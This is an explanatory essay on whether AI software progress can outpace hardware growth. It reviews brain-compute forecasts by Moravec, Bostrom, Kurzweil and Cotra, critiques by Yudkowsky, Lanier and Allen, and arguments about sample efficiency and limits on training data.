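# Can software outrun hardware? The forecast that software will match human cognition by the early 2040s

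## What the forecast claims and how software is separated from hardware

Several well-known forecasts put human-level artificial intelligence (AI), meaning programs that can do what the human mind does, in or near the 2040s. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human-level intellect around 2040, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2029 and a merger of people with machines at 2045. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a 30% chance that hardware as powerful as the human brain, at a similar cost, already existed, and a further 45% chance that it arrives by 2040. Ajeya Cotra's influential model of AI timelines originally gave a median of around 2050. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, that date may be more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated how fast software improves.

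The claim that software will match human cognition by the early 2040s comes from several forecasts, which do not all date the same event. Kurzweil's 2045 refers to something well beyond human-level AI. The AI Impacts estimate is about hardware and leaves open when anyone will write the software to run on it. AI Impacts counts software as human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour a human can produce, and notes that better software can make up for weaker hardware, and vice versa. Very efficient software could match a person on hardware weaker than a brain, and inefficient software could do so on hardware much stronger than one. So predicting when the hardware will be available is not enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

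### What "emulating human cognition" can mean

On the loosest reading, software emulates human cognition if it does the intellectual work people do to the same standard, however it works internally. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence this way, as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Software can meet this definition without resembling the brain or doing the same amount of calculation.

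A stricter reading concerns learning. People pick up a new job from some instruction and a few examples, and they keep what they learn. A program might do a lawyer's work after training on far more text than any lawyer reads, yet be unable to learn a new procedure by carrying it out. A learner's sample efficiency is how much it learns from a given amount of data. Bengio and colleagues present scenarios for 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which the ability to do work does not always come with the ability to learn. If rapid progress continues, AI systems complete many digital tasks that might take a professional a month, but learn on the job only "to some extent". They pick up new skills seamlessly while in use only in the scenario where progress accelerates.

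Taken literally, software that matches human cognition is a brain emulation, a program that copies the workings of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Building one would require a detailed map of that brain and a model of how its cells behave, neither of which is needed to build a language model. A successful emulation would learn as the original person did and do the same work. But a program can do an accountant's work without copying any accountant's brain.

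Most of the dates above concern work. Such forecasts use the brain as a benchmark for computing power. For example, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) took estimates of the brain's processing power, asked when computers would reach it, and then discussed ways of creating the software. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### Compute and the two sources of its growth

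Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Training compute is the calculation used to build a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the training data well. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In Epoch AI's list of notable models,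 the image classifier AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012, and the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025, roughly a billion times more.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Training and inference compute can partly replace each other, because a model that works through more intermediate steps before answering does better on hard problems without further training. Inference compute also determines how many copies of a model can run at once, and at what price. A program that matched a good scientist but cost $10,000 an hour to run would pass a test of ability but probably have little practical effect.

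A developer's compute can grow because a dollar buys better chips or because the developer spends more dollars. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts both as hardware, which covers the quality and quantity of computing equipment. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because chip quality depends on engineering and quantity depends on what investors will pay for. OpenAI, for example, tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025 while also using more efficient chips, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

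### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, through better algorithms or better data. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress. The essay from Epoch AI avoids that name on the ground that better data may account for most of the gain. Suppose last year's methods need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and this year's need 10^24. The compute-equivalent gain is then 3, because the old methods need three times as much compute to match the new ones. Effective compute combines this gain with the physical quantity:

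effective compute = physical compute × software gain since a base year

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) combined hardware and software gains in an early estimate of the growth of effective compute. They imagined researchers reaching the abilities of 2018 with the methods of 2012, using more compute, larger networks, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". Over that period, the compute used in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold, and efficiency at one image-classification task had improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They thought 25 was probably too low, because efficiency gains can only be measured once some program has reached the ability in question. Their starting point, AlexNet, was the first system to reach its level of ability,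 so the measurement leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up its predecessors.

An invented case with round numbers is easier to take apart. Let training compute grow 4-fold a year and software efficiency 3-fold, which is close to the rates that Ho and colleagues worked with for the years up to 2023. Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. The factors multiply, so a fair division of the credit needs logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

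ln 4 + ln 3 = 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485 = ln 12

Software supplies 1.099 / 2.485 of the growth, or about 44%, and compute supplies 56%. If chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold to bring compute growth up to 4-fold. Spending then accounts for about 39% of the total growth and better chips for only 16%. Epoch AI divides the growth of real training runs in the same way, among faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they account for almost three-quarters of the growth. However, Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

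Now set compute growth to zero in the invented case. The developer does not switch anything off. It keeps its present chips running and does as many FLOP next year as this year. If software efficiency goes on tripling, effective compute grows 3-fold a year, and the 12-fold gain that used to take one year takes about two years and three months. (A freeze on spending would be milder, since replacing worn-out chips with better ones would still add a factor of up to 1.5.)

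However, efficiency may stop tripling each year once compute is frozen. Suppose new ideas alone improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year, and the remaining factor of 2 appears only because larger training runs benefit more from methods already in use. With compute flat, effective compute would then grow 1.5-fold a year, and the 12-fold gain would take about six years. Before the freeze, an observer would have measured a 3-fold rate whether new ideas produced all of the improvement or only part of it, so the historical rate alone is not enough to determine which is true.

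Improvements of this kind are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the compute used. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that reduces training compute by a factor of 2 for a model with 10^5 parameters and by a factor of 10 for one with 10^15. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases by writing the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is flat, one number describes the gain and effective compute is a good summary. If f rises with C, part of what the formula counts as software progress came from buying more compute, and the 44% in the example overstates software's contribution.

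Distillation causes a different accounting problem. It means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Epoch AI's essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30-fold, but researchers usually count only the student's compute and leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also doesn't help developers build more capable models than the best existing ones. If the largest model anyone has trained took 10^25 FLOP, distillation makes its abilities available with less compute, but it does not let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to get something better. Effective compute does not clearly separate reproducing old abilities with less compute from producing new ones, and a forecast of human-level AI depends mainly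 on new abilities.

Prices are an even rougher guide to software progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes this to market forces and more efficient hardware as well as better algorithms. Treating the whole fall as software progress would therefore overstate that progress.

### Three senses of "outrun"

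People who say that software is outrunning hardware may mean any of the following:

- Rate: software efficiency grows faster than chip performance per dollar.
- Share: software adds more to ability than growth in compute does.
- Independence: software keeps improving when compute stops growing.

In all the hypothetical cases below, chip performance per dollar grows 50% a year, close to the 49% that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025. Shares of effective compute stand in for shares of ability.

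| Yearly growth, and what the software gains depend on | Rate | Share | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software 3-fold, compute 4-fold; gains come from new ideas | True | False | True |
| Software 3-fold, compute 4-fold; gains appear only with larger scale | True | False | False |
| Software 3-fold, compute 2-fold; gains appear only with larger scale | True | True | False |
| Software 1.2-fold, compute 4-fold; gains come from new ideas | False | False | True |

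The combination in which software beats compute growth but not chip improvement is missing because it can occur only if spending is falling. Compute growth is chip improvement multiplied by growth in spending.

Software can improve at a fast rate and still account for a minority share of progress, as it has in language modelling. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a set level of language modelling halved about every eight months, much faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Yet in the same data they credited 60–95% of the performance gains to the scaling of compute, which grew with budgets as well as with better chips. A short halving time is therefore good evidence on rate but weak evidence on share. It gives almost no evidence on independence, because compute was growing throughout the period they studied.

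### Four positions on the forecast

Disagreement about the early-2040s date comes down to four positions:

- Hardware growth sets the date: once calculation on the scale of the brain is cheap, researchers will find the software within a fairly short time, so a curve of computing power gives a usable forecast.
- Algorithms and data are the limit: a machine with ample FLOP still needs methods and training material that nobody may have yet, and no hardware curve shows when they will arrive.
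- Software can keep improving on fixed hardware: when AI systems do the research, each better system adds to the research workforce that builds the next, and Chan and colleagues think progress could accelerate this way through software alone.
- Software gains depend on growing compute: the largest improvements pay off only at larger scale, and researchers need large experiments to find them, so software would slow down soon after the supply of chips did.

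Some of these views are compatible. A researcher can believe both that missing algorithms are the obstacle today and that finding them will take ever larger experiments.

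## The case that hardware growth sets the date

The hardware forecasts share a method. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, extends the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and finds the year in which the trend reaches the estimate. This gives a date for hardware that can match the brain's speed. To predict when a machine will match human cognition, the forecaster must also argue that software will not lag far behind. The argument is usually that cheap computing lets more researchers afford to try more methods, and lets programs that learn from examples replace ones that people would otherwise have to write by hand.

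Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued this from the history of his field. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the machines in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because research groups bought ever cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During the same period machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country. In Moravec's example of programs that recognise printed letters, programmers using 10-MIPS computers built detectors for the parts of each letter by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

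This is decent evidence that weak computers held back vision and speech, but weaker evidence that they were the only obstacle. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, another of Moravec's examples, also needed hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers.

### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec wanted an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing, and he took it from the retina, whose job resembles something robots already did. The calculation has three steps:

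- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

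Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up from retina to brain, which assumes that a given volume of cortex does about as much computation as the same volume of retina. The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec accepted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but said the estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His hardware figure therefore assumes that somebody will have written that software.

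Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

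The date depends on the price of hardware. The best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to spend that on one artificial human when people were plentiful. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. Computing power that started at 500 MIPS in 1998 would reach 100 million MIPS around 2016 if it doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s, or around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, as it did in the 1980s.

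Moravec expected the software to take longer than the hardware. He compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and expected it to cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, by the late 2040s. People usually associate him with a date of about 2040, which falls after the arrival of the hardware but before computers master those last skills.

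Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, argued that the programs would come without "great theories or insights". Evolution produced intelligence through small steps, each of which worked well enough to survive, and he thought engineers could do the same. He sketched four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, expected by about 2010, would have a lizardlike 5,000 MIPS and do only what its programs covered. A mouselike generation with 100,000 MIPS would learn from reward and punishment, a monkeylike one with 5 million MIPS would rehearse actions in simulation, and one with 100 million MIPS would reason abstractly. Sales of each generation would pay for the next and draw in more developers, so progress would depend on the early robots finding buyers as well as on chips.

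### Bostrom's range and Kurzweil's two dates

Bostrom used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as the low end of a range. For the high end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5 × 10^3 synapses (junctions between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Getting from there to 10^14 takes about six doublings, and getting to 2.5 × 10^17 takes a little over 17. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, Bostrom dated the low end to between 2004 and 2008 and the high end to between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to another decade before AI researchers, as opposed to weapons laboratories, could experiment with such machines.

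Bostrom's reason for expecting software soon afterwards came from neuroscience. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. Results like this suggested to him that the cortex is a fairly general learning device, whose specialised parts form through experience. If so, a programmer would need a few learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, but would not have to copy a separate inborn design for every skill. He made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. In a 2008 postscript, he added that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it a probability below 50%.

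Kurzweil's dates rest on a much steeper curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument of his book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations a second, and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, or a billion times that amount. Each year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10^26 calculations a second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second, so a year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil calls this the singularity and dates it to 2045. His earlier date, 2029, is for a computer that passes the Turing test, meaning that its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

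AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the disruption should wait until machines exceed all of humanity by a factor of a billion, when they would equal it more than a decade earlier. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. But he never used that growth to calculate a date for the software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, among others, also disputed the claim that understanding of the brain grows exponentially.

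### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Bostrom asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. Modern AI systems must also be trained, which can take far more. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second for 32 years performs about 10^23 operations, fewer than developers now use to train one large model. In the 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra therefore asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

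According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra began by estimating how much training compute such a system would need with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she weighted several comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors".

| Anchor | Comparison | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
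| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | As above, with feedback after weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

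The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time and that they computed, on average, as fast as a nematode worm. For the lifetime anchor, she raised the raw figure of about 10^27 because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They start from a network that does about as much calculation per second of experience as the brain, and use the measured behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many pieces of training data it needs. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse, which is immediate for predicting the next word but might be years for running a company. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds, and called the horizon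 the largest uncertainty in the model.

She then projected how the gap between the requirement and what a developer can afford would close from 2025 onwards:

- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years or so, up to a ceiling that differs between anchors.
- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

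For each year, the model adds up the weight of all the requirements a developer could afford by then. The total was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra chose 2050 as her median.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her forecast to 2040, partly because of the price of computing. Hadshar lists three corrections in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The newest chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Multiplied together, these corrections mean that a dollar buys roughly ten times as much computing as she had assumed.

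### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the prospect of human-level AI since the 1990s, thinks forecasts of this kind are worthless for predicting dates. Yudkowsky (2021) wrote his critique, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, as a fictional dialogue with Moravec and with Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked.

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a builder needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing but have no comparable way to graph knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how the need for computing falls as knowledge grows. They cannot estimate that need from the brain's operations, because an AI system will use its operations very differently. He notes that the brain also runs on about 20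 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it when computers match the brain's operations.

Cotra's model includes a term for software progress, as Yudkowsky has his imaginary Open Philanthropy reply, so it does not assume that developers will keep using 2020 methods at 2020 efficiency. Epoch AI's guide adds that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so Cotra's model might serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date, since any cleverer approach would succeed sooner.

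Yudkowsky answers that new methods do more than reduce the computing that old ones need. If the computing needed for a given task had halved every two or three years, a programmer using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the game in the 2010s. But in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computing would have helped them little. The example shows a weakness in any forecast that models software progress as a smooth trend.

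A smooth curve cannot represent the arrival of a method that makes previously useless computing power useful. However, the example does not show whether the forecast is too early or too late. Yudkowsky also thought 2050 was too late. When his imaginary opponents ask how an uninformative estimate can be predictably too late, he concedes that the objection is partly fair, but he treats the estimate being uninformative and its being too late as separate claims.

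Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had yet appeared. The closest candidate was the move around 2024 to models that use more computing to work through an answer. Alexander traces the Bio Anchors model's error to its software term.

### How far the software term moves the date

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this halving time to two or three years because, she reasoned, researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. According to Alexander, her estimate amounts to growth of about 30% a year, compared with a measured 200%, or 3-fold. He suggests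 that AlexNet's task was easy and that researchers had already found most of the savings on it.

A simplified version of the model shows what this does to the date. Replace the anchors with a single requirement of 10^35 FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's weighted range. Let a dollar buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, as in her original settings, and keep her trends for prices and spending. The requirement falls within reach when

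spending × FLOP per dollar × software gain since 2020 = 10^35

If software efficiency doubles every three years, software would match human cognition around 2049. The training run would cost roughly $440 billion, assuming 3 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar and an 800-fold gain in software efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, the match would come around 2033, with a training run costing about $16 billion and a 1.6-million-fold gain in software efficiency.

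| Software gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Year the requirement is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | Halving every three years, within Cotra's range | 2049 |
| 1.68-fold | Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, unadjusted | 2040 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2037 |
| 3-fold | The measured rate Alexander uses | 2033 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2028 |

The range and best guess in the table come from Epoch AI's essay on software progress, which puts the high end at 50-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have passed the requirement of 10^35 by 2025. Since no transformative AI appeared that year, either the rate or the requirement would have to be wrong.

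The table also leaves out Cotra's ceiling on total software gains, which matters as much as the rate. Suppose software triples every year but can never improve more than a thousandfold from its 2020 level, the limit she set for the genome anchor. The gains run out in 2026, and the date returns to about 2048. Anyone who uses the faster rate to argue for the early 2030s must also assume that software can improve a millionfold. And if part of the measured gain appears only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, multiplying it by the growth in compute counts some of the progress twice.

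More complete models also give earlier dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 model lets AI speed up its own development, which by Alexander's account moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's later measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. Crox also raised the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do, so faster software progress explains only part of that shift.

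Slower growth in spending can outweigh faster progress in software. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about several of Cotra's inputs. As Hadshar reports, they expected the compute needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, faster than Cotra assumed for software. But their answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years and that compute prices would halve every 4.1 years. With those inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090.

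### What the hardware record bears out

The forecasts of raw computing power have done well. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, according to a postscript by Bostrom, which put it past Moravec's brain estimate and inside Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. Bostrom's high end has fallen too. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and even spread over nine months that is 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, some 200 times his 10^17. (AI chips get some of their speed from less precise arithmetic, so the comparison is rough.)

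An earlier forecast by Moravec underestimated how fast hardware would improve. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but Blue Gene/L was already 26 times faster than that in 2005.

Cotra's original settings imply a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, very close to the compute used to train Grok 4. Her growth rates for spending and for the price of computing were also roughly right, according to Alexander, though she left out that training runs would get longer. The superforecasters did worse. They expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar notes that the cost had already passed that figure in 2023.

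Kurzweil's curve looks much less secure. It rises from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations a second for $1,000 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which requires a doubling about every six months. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, the same billionfold increase would take about 52 years.

The expectation that software would quickly follow hardware has a poorer record than the hardware curves. Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI in 2005, when hardware had already passed Moravec's threshold, or in 2008. He had also doubted that backpropagation, which trains neural networks by passing errors backwards through their layers, would work beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train their largest models.

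## The case that algorithms and data are the limit

Critics of the hardware forecasts had long expected software to lag. In September 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto*, published in the online magazine Edge, that software followed a "reverse Moore's Law": as processors became faster and memory cheaper, programs became slower and more bloated until they used up the gain.

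Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Around 1990 the job took an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop with much more storage, and the job ran overnight. Part of the explanation is that, with many algorithms, doubling the size of a problem more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the size, a computer that is 100 times faster can handle only 10 times as much data in the same time. If it also has 100 times as many files to index, the job takes 100 times longer than before. Lanier added that the capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of their connections, that big programs carry old code whose parts fit together badly, and that programmers in a hurry create problems for those who work on the code later.

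Lanier granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he saw no evidence that faster chips would overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also doubted that a neural network could simply grow until it had an insight and rewrote the system beneath it. In every example he knew, things that could change quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

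### Kurzweil's answers to Lanier and Allen

Kurzweil replied in *One Half an Argument*, also in Edge, that software was improving exponentially too, but more slowly. In 1985 a speech recogniser cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By about 2001 one cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors.

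Even on those figures, software falls far behind hardware. Between 2001 and 2045, doubling every six years multiplies software productivity about 160-fold, while doubling every year multiplies hardware price-performance about 18 trillion-fold. But Lanier was concerned with how quickly a program responds, and Kurzweil with how much a team of programmers can build. Neither measured how much compute a given ability needs. Ho and colleagues found that this has fallen quickly in language modelling, so the "reverse Moore's Law" is now a poor description of AI software.

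Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be fragile, citing the programs that land aircraft. For AI, he counted on neural networks and other self-organising methods, which can become more complex without a programmer writing every rule. Developers later built their strongest AI systems that way. His plan to obtain the software of intelligence by modelling the brain was less successful as a forecast. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031. His main evidence was one researcher's models of about a dozen regions involved in hearing.

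In 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. To reach the singularity by 2045, they wrote, "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". Programs would also have to be much smarter, which they thought required a scientific understanding of human cognition that barely existed. They expected research to run into a "complexity brake", because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the deeper they go into a natural system. They also wrote that conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

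AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides the argument into three routes: understanding the brain, copying it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they measured neither the speed of progress nor the distance left to cover. Without both measurements, slow progress towards a distant goal does not rule out reaching it by a particular year.

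Kurzweil published his answer, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), within days. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints parts of both articles, includes his comparison of technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. He argued that individual projects are similarly unpredictable but the overall trend is not. When one approach reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, the pressure to find a successor grows.

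The comparison works well for the price of computing, which averages over thousands of engineering projects and has a long record. It works less well if human-level AI depends on one or two particular insights that are still missing, because there are too few events to average over and Kurzweil had no curve of past insights to extend.

He had a better reply to the complexity brake. If every neural circuit had its own design, describing the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the design has to fit in the genome, and he put its share there at tens of millions of bytes. The brain must therefore repeat a modest number of patterns many times over. This limits how complicated the answer can be, though it doesn't limit how long people take to find it. (The combination of a safe is short too.)

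Developers made most of their progress by building systems from scratch. They built language models without the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves considered necessary, and Kurzweil had already pointed out in 2011 that much of AI had advanced with little insight into the brain. Only the objection's point about timing still holds.

### What current methods may lack

More recent critics name specific gaps. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, spent over a hundred hours trying to build small tools from language models for his own production work. He concluded in a June 2025 essay that it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models because they lack some fundamental abilities. The most important is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience while in use. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel doubted that anyone would solve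 this within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

A year later, Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, argued that models had made little progress in sample efficiency and had improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. One might hope that larger models will fix this, since they learn more from each example. Patel's counterargument uses the equation that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted to its language models in a 2022 study known by the name of one of them, Chinchilla:

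error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The parameter and data terms are added, so a larger model can at best reduce the parameter term to zero. When a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. Removing it lets the data term grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. That cuts the data requirement by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. He estimates that humans are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models, so under this equation no amount of scaling closes the gap.

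This argument is strong for training on text from scratch but weaker for learning on the job, because the equation does not describe how much a trained model can learn from a few examples in its prompt.

AI companies are betting that the gap will not matter much. According to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, they train models on millions of tasks with checkable answers, in thousands of simulated settings, and expect the models to develop general problem-solving skill. Patel accepts part of the economic case. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent developer would be a hopeless trainee, but a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. So the dispute is about how often a job brings up problems that nobody could have trained for in advance. Such problems may make up nearly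 all of a researcher's work but only a little of an accountant's.

### How long the text will last

The argument that data is the limit starts with the supply of human writing. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) reported an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about 9 trillion words of high-quality text were available, and that language models would reach this limit around 2026. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a 2025 forum post, gives a later date of 2028 to 2031 but includes no calculation to support it.

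The Chinchilla study found that developers who double a model's size should also double its training tokens. Doubling both quadruples the training compute, so a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year needs twice as much text each year. At that pace, finding ten times as much text as expected delays the shortage of training text by only 3.3 years.

The 2026 limit on high-quality text has turned out to be flexible. Nine trillion words is about 12 trillion tokens, and Understanding AI cites research in which models could train on the same text up to four times with little loss, making the supply equivalent to nearly 50 trillion tokens. Patel puts the training data of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If the upper end of that range is right, developers must already be using text that Epoch AI did not count as high-quality, or text that models wrote.

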